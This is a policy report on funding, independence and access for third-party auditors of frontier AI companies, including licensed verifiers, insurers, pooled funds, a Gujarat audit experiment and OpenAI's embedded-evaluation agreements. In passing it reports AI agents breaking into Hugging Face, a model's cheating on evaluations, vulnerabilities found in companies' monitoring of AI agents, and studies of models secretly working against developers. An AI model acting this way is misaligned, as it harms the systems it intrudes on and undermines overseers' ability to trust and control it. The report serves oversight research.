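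The companies are therefore due to hire auditors a month before they must have the minimum standards. This could work well if the auditors help to identify what the standards should cover. But an auditor that helps to write a control and later reports on whether it works would be judging its own advice. An auditor hired in a hurry may also accept a narrow contract. It should be clear by the December deadline whether each company has an auditor, but the contracts would be much more informative, because they should specify what the auditor can examine and whether it can publish its findings.

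The Accord could still have legal consequences in Illinois, where large developers must follow their own published frameworks from 2028. If a developer writes its Accord commitments into its framework, breaking them could violate state law. Companies that want to keep the Accord voluntary have a reason to leave those commitments out of their frameworks.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would put testing requirements into federal law. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, supports it. Ted Lieu, a Democrat who co-chairs the House AI caucus, called for a committee vote in September, and in October the bill still appeared to be waiting for one. A federal law could also replace much of the Illinois system. Illinois lets developers comply by meeting a federal rule that its emergency management agency has approved as equivalent, but the rule must require independent audits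 at least as strict as the state's. The Accord almost certainly does not qualify, because it does not require anything.

The administration's next policy document may come from its Super Intelligence Force. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that this group of officials, which Trump announced on 4 October, has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Its report would be due around the beginning of February, just after the companies' second deadline.

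### The case for licensed private verifiers

Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a more ambitious use of private auditors in 2023. Fathom has promoted a similar plan. According to Keller Scholl's *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the government in both plans decides what outcomes AI developers must achieve, such as keeping a certain kind of risk below a set level. It licenses private verifiers, which work out how to test for those outcomes. A developer that opts in must obtain a verifier's certificate and receives some protection from lawsuits in return. A verifier whose clients fall short of the outcomes can lose its licence.

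The plan sensibly divides the work between legislators and private firms. Legislators are entitled to decide how much risk the public should bear, but they are poorly equipped to choose a test for biological knowledge or deception, and a test written into law could be out of date within months. Private firms can hire specialists and change their methods quickly, and if they compete, they also have a reason to look for better methods.

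Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* adds evidence that the present market works badly. Shea Brown, who runs the audit firm BABL AI, says that clients cannot tell which firms are competent. Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence has to help every client define a good result because there are no clear standards. It is also unclear who would be liable if a system passed an evaluation and then caused harm. A licence could help with the first problem by showing buyers which firms meet a minimum requirement. The other two require standards and liability rules, but California dropped the state standards from SB 813.

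Scholl, a policy analyst, thinks the plan would fail because developers would choose their verifier. A strict verifier would find more problems, take longer and cost more, so developers would choose a more lenient one. The verifiers that stayed in business would do the minimum the government required as quickly and cheaply as possible, much as credit rating agencies gave banks the ratings they wanted before 2008. Customers might not demand stricter verification, because much of the harm from an AI system could fall on people who never bought it. The buyer of a building, by contrast, wants strict fire codes because a fire would hurt them.

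Supporters can reply that a lenient verifier would lose its licence. Whether that threat is enough depends on how likely the verifier is to get caught. Suppose a strict verifier makes a yearly profit of π, and a lenient one makes π + g because it attracts more clients. Each year there is a probability p that the regulator discovers the leniency and removes the licence. If the firm discounts future profits at a rate r, being strict is worth about π/r and being lenient about (π + g)/(r + p). Leniency pays if

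g/π > p/r

With a discount rate of 10% and a 2% yearly chance of losing its licence, a verifier gains from leniency if it raises profits by more than 20%. If the chance is 10%, the verifier gains only if leniency more than doubles its profits. The model leaves out professional pride. It also assumes that a disgraced firm has no other business, so it probably overstates how much a large accounting firm with many other clients would fear removal.

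Scholl's objection is strong for rare catastrophes. If the regulator waits for a disaster to show that a verifier was careless, p may be tiny and the penalty may come years too late. Governments also hesitate to shut down large auditors when only a few exist, since the clients would have no other auditor to use. So licence removal does not answer the objection if removal depends on bad outcomes.

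Oversight works much better if regulators look for bad audits before anyone is hurt. They could repeat a sample of each verifier's tests, plant known faults to see whether the verifier finds them, and impose smaller penalties for smaller failures. California has some measures of this kind. Under SB 813, the agency must be able to consider poor documentation, misrepresentation and conflicts of interest when deciding whether to remove a verifier's status. AB 1405 protects an auditor's employees who report misconduct, which should make leniency harder to hide. But neither law requires the state to repeat any audit work.

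According to Scholl, another advantage of Hadfield and Clark's version over Fathom's is that it would let the verifier impose meaningful penalties on a developer. Without that power, the verifier's main sanction is to refuse a certificate, which means losing the client. Smaller penalties would help in minor disputes, although a developer that disliked them could still move to a more lenient verifier.

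Assigning verifiers to developers at random would end that kind of shopping. Scholl argues that it would also destroy the competition that was supposed to improve testing, but this seems too pessimistic. A regulator could send more work to verifiers that found more of the planted faults, so they would compete to satisfy the regulator instead of the developer. This would be hard to run, since Fathom concedes that in many areas nobody yet knows how to measure AI systems well. But any licensing system requires a regulator that can tell good audits from bad ones.

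### Insurers and large buyers

An insurer has a better reason than most verifiers to want an accurate audit, because it pays if the system causes damage. It can refuse to cover companies that have not met a standard, or charge them more, so a standard can spread without legislation. Suppose a hospital wants insurance for an AI agent that handles patients' appointments and records. The insurer asks for an audit report, the hospital passes the request to its software supplier, and the supplier may then ask the developer of the underlying model for evidence.

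Insurance has been tied to safety testing and inspection before. American insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the new hazards of electricity, and it later wrote safety standards and tested products against them. The German boiler inspectors who became the first TÜV also combined inspection with insurance.

There is little evidence so far that insurers call for outside audits of AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the risk from AI agents falls under "silent coverage", meaning existing policies that neither mention AI nor charge for it. An insurer that has not priced a risk has little reason to ask for an audit of it. Some insurers have begun to exclude AI from their policies, and a few offer explicit cover, but the terms are inconsistent. The report recommends that insurers consider which standards a customer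 has met, and perhaps make some of them a minimum for cover, which suggests that this is not yet common practice.

The report has more than 30 authors, including people from insurers, universities, Anthropic and OpenAI. But its lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance and certification and would profit if insurers began to require standards. AIUC also offers a combined assessment with the American accountants' institute, according to Desai. The assessment pairs SOC 2, an established type of report on how a company protects data, with AIUC's own standard for AI agents, and includes new technical tests every quarter. The offering shows that firms are preparing to sell such audits, but not that insurers require them.

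Insurers may also have the least influence over the worst risks. Trout and colleagues advise them to consider excluding losses they cannot yet insure, such as those from a failure at the company that supplies the underlying model. Three suppliers account for more than 80% of deployments, so one fault could produce claims from thousands of customers at once. Excluding these losses is prudent, but it removes the insurer's financial reason to prevent them.

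Policy limits have a similar effect. An insurer whose cover stops at $1 billion pays only 1% of the cost of a $100 billion disaster. Trout and colleagues think the largest risks will need special arrangements, such as a mutual insurer owned by the leading developers or a government backstop. Until those exist, insurance is more likely to improve how a hospital or bank uses an AI agent than to influence whether a developer releases a dangerous model.

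Large buyers can require audits more directly, by making them a condition of a contract. SOC 2 spread largely this way, as corporate customers came to expect it from software suppliers even though no general law required it. Governments could also require audits from their suppliers, and Trout and colleagues recommend that they recognise effective private standards in their purchasing.

There is more evidence that companies using AI want independent assurance than that they require it from suppliers. Such companies told Fathom that they need it but have no reliable way to find it or judge its quality. Fathom itself campaigns for verification, and companies that say they need assurance may still buy from suppliers that lack it. Some buyers may also be unable to insist on an audit. A company that depends on one of the few leading models can demand an audit from the small firm that built an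 application on it, but has much less bargaining power over the model's developer.

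## Who pays the bodies that set and apply standards

Illinois leaves developers to pay for their own audits, and under the White House Accord each company is to hire its own auditor. In October 2026, as Anthropic and OpenAI prepared to let evaluators work inside the companies, CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that nobody had settled how to fund such work. "To a degree, the problem, as always, is money," said Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University.

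A payer can influence a result without asking for anything, so a body's independence depends a lot on who can stop paying it because of a particular finding, and how soon.

### Five ways to pay

| Who pays | Main pressure on the body | Who can withdraw the money | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The audited company | Keep the client, and keep the price low enough to win the contract | The company, when it next chooses an auditor | Audits under Illinois's SB 315 |
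| Members, through dues | Avoid rules that the largest members dislike | Any member that leaves | Frontier Model Forum |
| Philanthropic donors | Study what the donors think important | A few large donors, when their grants end | METR |
| Government | Follow ministers' priorities, which may include helping the country's AI industry | Ministers or legislators, through the budget | AISI |
| A pooled industry fund | Satisfy whoever runs the fund | The contributing companies, unless a law makes them pay | The proposal by Koivula and Tlaie |

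A company has the most direct influence over an auditor when it pays that auditor itself. Funding a body through members' dues weakens this influence, because a member that leaves withdraws only its own share. Dues protect a coalition of four members less, since losing one could remove a large part of its budget. FINRA's members can hardly threaten to leave, because most brokerage firms need membership to do business with the public.

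Donors and governments usually don't sell the product being tested, but they have their own aims. A foundation that worries about human extinction may not pay for tests of discrimination in hiring. A government that wants AI investment may not welcome a report that frightens investors. I expect these aims to affect which questions evaluators study more than they affect the answers.

Annual renewal of a grant also gives a donor some of a client's power, even if the donor means well, because the donor can decline to renew after an unwelcome report. A donor who has paid for five years in advance cannot punish a report in the second year that way.

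### What an honest report can cost

Suppose an auditor earns $2 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the work for five years, so the client is worth $10 million in fees. The auditor finds a serious problem. If it writes a harsh report, there is a 40% chance that the developer drops it at once. If it plays the problem down, there is a 5% chance that someone exposes it, at a total cost of $20 million in fines, damages and lost business. On average, the two choices cost:

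Harsh report: 0.40 × $10 million = $4 million

Lenient report: 0.05 × $20 million = $1 million

The auditor is $3 million better off if it is lenient. To remove that advantage, the chance of exposure would have to rise to 20%, or the penalty to $80 million.

These figures are invented, and they count all fees as profit. If the auditor keeps only 30% of its fees as profit, a harsh report costs it $1.2 million on average, and it gains only $0.2 million by being lenient. If it keeps less than 25%, it makes more money by reporting honestly, even though the client can retaliate. The temptation to be lenient is therefore greatest when the auditor makes a large profit from the client, which is one reason to worry about auditors that also sell consulting.

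If a public body assigned auditors at random and paid the same fee, and the developer could not dismiss its auditor, a harsh report would no longer cost the auditor anything. Leniency would still cost the auditor $1 million on average, so honesty would pay $1 million more than leniency, even though the penalty and the chance of exposure have not changed.

That advantage is easily lost. If the developer can still get an auditor removed, perhaps by complaining about its security, a 10% chance of success is enough to bring the cost of a harsh report back up to $1 million. Random assignment also gives an auditor no reason to work hard. An auditor on a fixed fee saves money by testing less, so someone has to check its work.

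### The Gujarat experiment

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that tested random assignment and checking, though in a very different industry. Since 1996, plants with high potential for pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat had needed an annual audit. The plants chose and paid the auditors, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the plant and the state regulator.

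The rules for auditors were strict on paper. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify a firm for inaccurate reports. But both plants and auditors said that a plant could buy a report for as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. Proper measurements cost more than that, so some auditors presumably did not take them.

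The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly put half of the plants in each region under a new system with four parts:

1. Each plant had to use an auditor assigned at random.
2. The auditor received a flat fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
3. An independent technical agency repeated a random sample of the readings. Auditors knew that the chance of a re-check was 20%, but the visits were unannounced.
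4. From the start of the second year, auditors earned more if the re-checks showed that their readings were accurate.

At plants that stayed under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they looked plausible. Under the new system, auditors were 23 percentage points (about 80%) less likely to make such a false report.

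The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audit visit, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. (A standard deviation measures how far readings spread around their average.) The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, which is consistent with the regulator keeping its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

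Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new rules, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest people.

The researchers introduced all parts of the reform together, so it is harder to tell which part caused the improvement. They have some evidence from outside the randomised comparison that linking pay to accuracy helped on its own. The invented case above suggests why re-checks could matter as much as assignment. If re-checks raised the chance of exposure from 5% to 20%, leniency would cost the auditor $4 million on average, as much as a harsh report costs when the client can dismiss the auditor.

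### Credit rating agencies

A credit rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay, and borrowers that issue bonds commonly pay for their own ratings. Credit rating resembles AI evaluation more closely than pollution auditing does, because a rating is an opinion about a future risk that no instrument can measure.

Duflo and colleagues describe two 2011 studies of rating agencies. In one, Griffin and Tang examined an agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of loans or bonds divided into slices for investors. The internal team that monitored these ratings made more accurate judgements than the more business-oriented team that issued them, and the difference in accuracy predicted later downgrades. Some people in the agency evidently understood the risk better than its published ratings reflected.

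Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Neither study was an experiment, and two agencies can disagree for many reasons, but a difference in method would not easily explain why the gap grew with the amount of business at stake.

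Reforms have mostly left the basic arrangement in place. As of 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives. After the Enron scandal, three former SEC chairmen supported compulsory auditor rotation, but Congress did not adopt it. In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement under which rating agencies would get their fees upfront. This lets an agency be strict without risking its fee for the current rating, but the issuer can still take its next bond to another agency.

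### What carries over to AI

Direct payment is probably more dangerous in AI than it was in Gujarat or in the bond market, because there are so few AI developers. A rating agency with thousands of issuers can risk offending one of them, but an evaluator that specialises in the most advanced models may have only five possible clients. Losing one could cut its income by a fifth.

Random assignment also protects independence less in a small market. If a regulator assigned an evaluator to one of five developers at random each year, the chance that it would be assigned to a given developer again within the next five years would be about 67% (1 − 0.8⁵). The developer could not cancel the fee, but it might still influence the evaluator because it could later provide access, free use of its models or jobs. Evaluators also have different specialities. A team of biologists would be poorly suited to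 assessing whether a model might escape its developer's control, and some subjects may have only one or two qualified teams.

AI tests are also harder to re-check. An inspector can return to a chimney and repeat the reading, but AI test results depend on how the tester sets up the model, so two honest evaluators could get different results. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very hard to ensure that results apply much beyond the test's settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, added that each step from a model to a whole system to several interacting agents adds more sources of variation.

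A re-checker could still confirm simpler things from the records, such as whether the evaluator ran the tests it described and scored the answers correctly. These checks would have caught the Gujarat auditors who invented their readings, but not an evaluator who chose an easy test and ran it correctly, which is probably the more likely problem in AI.

The plants in Gujarat also faced a regulator that could fine them, close them or cut off their water and electricity, and they presumably cleaned up because accurate reports would now reach it. An honest report on an AI model is still useful without such a regulator, but a developer has less reason to act on it. Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other sectors. The finding I would trust most outside Gujarat is that the same auditors behaved differently under different terms, which is a reason to examine the contract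 before the character of the people who signed it.

### How evaluators support themselves

CNBC describes evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce as small groups that mostly operate as nonprofits. METR says that it is funded by donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies. It also says in its *Featured Research* that it takes no compensation for assessing the risks of AI systems, so a developer that dislikes a report has no fee to withhold. Its unpaid work on Claude Opus 5.5 was therefore normal practice.

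METR's first large grant came through the Audacious Project, which brings donors together to fund ambitious charitable work. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), the project raised about $38 million for METR and the research organisation RAND to jointly monitor AI systems for dangerous capabilities, including about $17 million for METR. An entry in METR's *Updates* from 14 August 2026 lists around $71 million in commitments over the previous six months. This self-reported figure is not a measure of METR's income for that period, because donors may pay their commitments over several years.

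METR's donors include Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, people from the trading firm Jane Street, and a pooled fund run by Longview Philanthropy. AISI is also a donor, so one of Britain's official evaluators helps fund a private one. A small part of METR's income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on the risk of losing control of AI. METR has enough sources that it could probably survive losing any one of them, though that depends on how evenly the money is spread.

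Developers do give METR free tokens, the units of text by which they charge for the use of their models. METR calls them "significant" and uses them for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. A developer could stop supplying them at any time. METR now has enough money to buy at least some of what it needs, but it cannot buy access to an unreleased model if the developer refuses.

METR also refuses donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies, according to its *Why donate?*. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, once wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, that METR was open to such gifts as long as they did not come from senior decision-makers and employees' donations stayed below half of METR's funding. She offered this as an example of how METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". The present rule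 is much better, but as METR states it, it covers employees and would not by itself stop a gift from someone who has left a developer or who owns shares in one.

Some other nonprofits depend more visibly on one donor. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists three grants from the foundation Coefficient Giving in 2026, totaling about $26 million, of which $22.7 million came in October. Epoch AI's trouble over FrontierMath came from a contract with a developer, and a large unrestricted grant makes it easier to refuse such contracts. But Epoch AI could have to shrink if Coefficient Giving decided to give less.

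Arena is an example of the commercial alternative. It is now a large business, and some of its customers are companies that it also ranks. Because its rankings rely on visitors' votes, its staff have little room to favour a customer in any single comparison. They have much more room when they write the rules, such as those on private testing, and a good customer's wishes could influence them. This is a reason for concern, but it is not evidence that Arena has sold a favourable rule.

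### Donors, former employers and the charge of bias

Not everyone is satisfied with philanthropic funding. In an open letter on embedded evaluators, the AI Evaluator Forum called for companies to rely on evaluators who are "meaningfully independent". After the letter was published, Bak-Coleman examined the forum's twelve member organisations in November 2026 and argued that many of them did not meet that description.

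Bak-Coleman points to the structure of the field, in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities set up or support evaluators, and staff move among all three. Much of the charitable money comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has given heavily to work on catastrophic risks from AI. Bak-Coleman mapped these connections, largely using AI, and invited readers to correct the map.

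One of his examples is Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight, a member of the forum. Hedley had been a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI, a research fellow at CSET and a programme director at Longview Philanthropy, which also supports METR. Another is Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, who had been a founding adviser at Transluce. To Bak-Coleman's examples one could add Barnes herself, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before founding METR, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*

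Bak-Coleman judges the evaluators by a test from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details of a conflict would have "materially less trust in the assessment". He asks how readers would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluators were called "Cleaner Futures". He expects defenders to say that some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles and that some former employees have sold theirs. He thinks this misses the point, because the public must be able to see that oversight is independent.

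METR's rules on payments and donations address some of this, and make METR quite different from a foundation that an oil or tobacco company funds directly. They don't address his complaints about donors who have money in AI companies or about former colleagues.

These ties also differ a good deal in strength. Koivula and Tlaie point out that people who leave an AI company often cannot sell their shares for some time. An evaluator who still held such shares would lose money if a harsh report hurt the company. Someone who left years ago and owns no shares has a much weaker reason to be lenient, and may have left because they distrusted the company. A rule that barred both would exclude many of the few people who know how these models work. METR already has trouble hiring, which Barnes once blamed partly on the salaries that AI companies offer. Business Standard reports that the difficulty has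 continued despite METR's fundraising.

Bak-Coleman names no evaluation that a tie distorted, and his argument does not depend on one. He links to medical evidence on industry-sponsored drug trials, where companies fund studies of their own products. This is weaker evidence about a charity whose donors own shares in a developer, particularly when those donors are paying to find out whether AI is dangerous.

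METR's record is some evidence that it is not simply lenient toward developers. In 2026 its staff tested the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor AI agents inside each company, the second time with a colleague from Redwood Research. According to METR, they found several new vulnerabilities at each company. METR also made GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating public. An evaluator that wanted above all to please developers would probably not have published these findings. But the findings cannot show what METR decided not to study, or whether it softened anything.

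Evaluators could be biased towards exaggerating what models can do as well as towards excusing what companies do. A donor who gives millions because they fear a catastrophe may find an alarming result more interesting than a dull one. A developer may not mind an alarming result, since evidence that its model can do a week's work unaided is also good advertising. METR's handling of GPT-5.6 Sol is mildly reassuring, because it did not promote the most dramatic of its estimates.

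I think shared donors are the more serious problem. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists the main supporters of FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does AI safety research. They include Coefficient Giving, which is Epoch AI's largest recent donor, and Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which are both among METR's supporters. If several organisations with the same few backers agree, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because they may all have neglected the same question, even if no donor ever mentioned a result.

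Testing whether money biases AI evaluations would require a comparison like the one in Gujarat. Evaluators with different funders could assess the same model from the same evidence, and another team could check the assessments without knowing who did each one. Nobody seems to have tried this. Until someone does, the ties justify disclosure, recusal and perhaps a search for new donors, but not dismissing the results.

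### A pooled assessment fund

Koivula and Tlaie proposed in July 2025 that the leading AI companies pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At the time, the top companies' capital spending ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion, so each would have owed roughly $10 million to $50 million. Those contributions would be substantial compared with METR's $71 million in commitments but trivial for the companies.

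An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with input from industry and civil society. It would decide who qualified as an assessor and which methods were acceptable, and it would rotate assessors after a set period with one company. Assessors would have a protected way to report interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum could start the fund by expanding its existing AI Safety Fund, which also takes philanthropic money.

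The proposal copies one important part of the Gujarat reform, the central payment. In the invented case above, the developer could no longer end a $10 million relationship. Retaliating against the fund would also be less effective. If four companies contributed equally and one left in anger over a report, the fund would lose a quarter of its money, but the assessor could still finish its contract.

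The fund would also need re-checks. Koivula and Tlaie mention the "four-eyes principle", under which a second person reviews important work, but a colleague's review is weaker than an unannounced check by another organisation. Rotation would help less than they seem to expect. Gujarat already limited auditors to three years in a row at the same plant, and false reports were still common, because the plant also chose the next auditor. Under a pooled fund the company would not choose its assessors, so rotation might at least prevent them from becoming too friendly with its staff. However, each rotation would replace a team that had learned how that company's models behave.

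Capital spending is also an awkward basis for the contributions. A developer that rents computing power spends far less on buildings and chips than one that owns data centres, although its models may be just as dangerous. Companies that use the same data centres for AI and other services could dispute how much of the cost to count. A charge based on the computing power used to train and run advanced models would match the risk better, but someone outside the companies would have to verify the figures.

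Who runs the fund matters more than the formula. The companies under assessment control the Frontier Model Forum. If they also helped to appoint the fund's managers and approve its methods, they would collectively keep much of the influence that each had given up individually. They could approve only tests that none of them feared, without needing to agree on a lenient assessor. A safer design would let the companies comment publicly on methods but give them no vote on appointments, contracts or assessors.

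METR would find it hard to decide whether to accept a grant from the pool, since critics might reasonably call it indirect industry money. If METR refused on principle, the fund would have to do without one of the best-qualified evaluators and could pay only those willing to accept the criticism.

A voluntary fund also has no good way to deal with a company that stops paying. Sanctions for retaliation would have little force if a company could escape them by leaving, and the companies with the most to hide would have the strongest reason to leave. A legal duty to contribute would solve this. It would also let the fund promise assessors several years of work without the risk that the next report would break up the fund. Illinois legislators have already made audits compulsory for large developers, so they could add a levy and a public body to assign the auditors without inventing a new kind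 of law. The developers that supported the Illinois audit might not support it if they could no longer choose the auditor.

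## Access to company systems and the right to publish

A levy on developers could give evaluators secure funding, but it would not give them access to a company's systems. METR takes no payment from developers, yet it still needs their help with most of its risk assessments. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 assessments from March 2023 to September 2026, and the developer took part in 12. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, which anyone can download.

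### What a developer can withhold

The simplest form of access lets an evaluator send requests to a model and read its answers. This can show that a model behaves badly, but often not why. To find out, the evaluator may need the model's raw chain of thought, its internal calculations, or checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. An evaluator who knows nothing about the training data or the company's own tests may also miss a weakness that the company has already found.

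Employees can fill some of these gaps. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says they "help you find your blind spots" (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

Evaluators also need enough time to test a model. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR had less time with OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in 2025 than with the earlier o1. METR expected that more effort would have produced higher scores, so its results may have understated what the models could do. OpenAI denied compromising on safety.

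Even investigators with good access can run short of time. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated the break-in. Mother Jones reports that they had two days on site at first and six in total. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly less reliable than human researchers.

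A developer can use any of these things to reward or punish an evaluator without breaking a contract. It could offer two weeks with one model and three days with the next, and blame the launch schedule. The evaluator might never find out whether its last report affected the decision.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Two audits can reach the same conclusion and deserve very different amounts of trust, depending on what the auditors saw. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

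- **AAL-1** represents the best of current practice. Auditors depend heavily on information from the company and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system.
- **AAL-2** gives auditors more non-public information, so they depend less on the company's word. They can also draw broader conclusions about risks across the company.
- **AAL-3** goes further in the same direction. Auditors take less for granted as they examine the company's systems, processes and risks.
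- **AAL-4** gives auditors enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company.

They recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They think AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, for technical and organisational reasons. AAL-4 would be hard because an auditor could not simply accept a company's list of training runs, which might be incomplete. The auditor would need, for example, another way to account for the company's computing power and to confirm that nobody had altered the records.

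Most testing before a model's release probably belongs at AAL-1. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* describes giving outside teams early checkpoints and letting them apply their own methods. For GPT-5, the tests covered subjects including deception, cyberattacks and planning laboratory work. Such tests can reveal a lot about the model but very little about whether the company follows its own safety procedures.

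Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and they want the finding to lapse when those conditions change. A company can alter a model or the software around it within days of an audit. Under their proposal, the public would see a summary or a redacted report, while the company's board, its executives and in some cases regulators would receive the full version. The company could correct factual errors but should not unduly influence the conclusions.

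Several of the paper's authors worked for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which later signed agreements with OpenAI. They had an interest in asking for more access, but they also knew from experience what evaluators could not see.

### The METR and Redwood pilot

METR and Redwood Research tried embedded evaluation on a small scale at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026, looking at how the company monitors its own AI agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each group sent one researcher. The researchers could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them on site, and they worked on company devices that stayed in the building.

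The evaluators found several new vulnerabilities in the monitoring. OpenAI said it had since fixed all those that affected its safeguards in production, but the evaluators had not verified this. Their findings applied to the system as it stood on or before 21 July. OpenAI was expanding the system during the pilot, so it may have changed a good deal by the time the evaluators published on 22 October.

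The pilot doesn't fit neatly into any of the four levels. The researchers saw more than an outside tester usually does, but they spent three weeks on only one system. AAL-2 calls for a view of risks across the company.

OpenAI received a 61-page report. METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary and let OpenAI redact sensitive information from it. They could not independently disclose what OpenAI redacted, although they could in some earlier evaluations. They said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

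The right to disclose redactions makes a big difference to what a reader can infer from a clean report. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a company's monitoring has a serious fault. Evaluators would find such a fault 80% of the time, and the company would remove it from the public summary in half of those cases. If the summary mentions no serious fault and the evaluators cannot disclose redactions, the chance that there is one anyway is

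0.3 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) / [0.3 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) + 0.7] ≈ 20%

If the evaluators can say that the company removed an important finding, and they do not say so, the chance is

(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7) ≈ 8%

These figures are invented, and OpenAI did let METR and Redwood report that they had found faults. But if a later summary under the same terms reported no faults, readers would have much less reason to feel reassured.

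### The September pledges

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with employee-level access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same that day, calling it "employee-like access" (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Ten days later, OpenAI said that outsiders would be able to assess its models during training as well as before release. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* that the company had named no partner and set no terms.

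By October, Anthropic was preparing to bring in evaluators under its pledge. It had already shown that it was willing to let outsiders examine a sensitive system when it let METR test its internal monitoring, but that test is not evidence that any outsider has had the same access as an employee.

OpenAI announced its first agreements, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said the work also supported its commitments under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz thought this claim plausible but noted that OpenAI had not mentioned Altman's much stronger pledge.

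### OpenAI's four agreements

Apollo Research published detailed terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce did so in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The table combines these with OpenAI's announcement and press accounts of it. Much less is clear about the other two agreements.

| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
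| Scope | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second assessment, of monitoring, agreed provisionally | How well OpenAI's own tests detect faults such as deception and manipulation | Monitoring and debugging training runs by studying the model's internal workings |
| Duration | Four months, with six people | Unclear | Six weeks from early December | Unclear |
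| Choice of staff | OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may speak to; Apollo can suggest names | Unclear | OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part | Unclear |
| Redaction | Confidential information, including evidence, but not findings that are merely unfavourable | Confidential information | Intellectual property and other non-public information; no results on models that OpenAI uses only internally | Confidential information |
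| Disclosure of limits | May explain its working conditions and how redactions affect its conclusions | Unclear | Will list its requests for more access and OpenAI's answers, and may say if redactions affected its conclusions | Unclear |

Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. METR can set its own priorities within the run and study checkpoints, records of the model's behaviour and OpenAI's monitoring data. Choosing the largest run was sensible because a company would find it hard to pass off an unimportant run as its largest. But OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote, quoted by Mother Jones, that the scope was "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October. METR had said that evaluators should ideally have about as much access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

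Transluce will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read their raw chains of thought. It can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. If the two disagree, Transluce can take the dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings.

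The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious restriction, because a company may use a model for months before releasing it, or never release it. If Transluce found that such a model deceived its users, the committee would know, but the public would not learn of it from Transluce's report. The committee is supposed to be independent of OpenAI's management, but it is part of OpenAI's governance.

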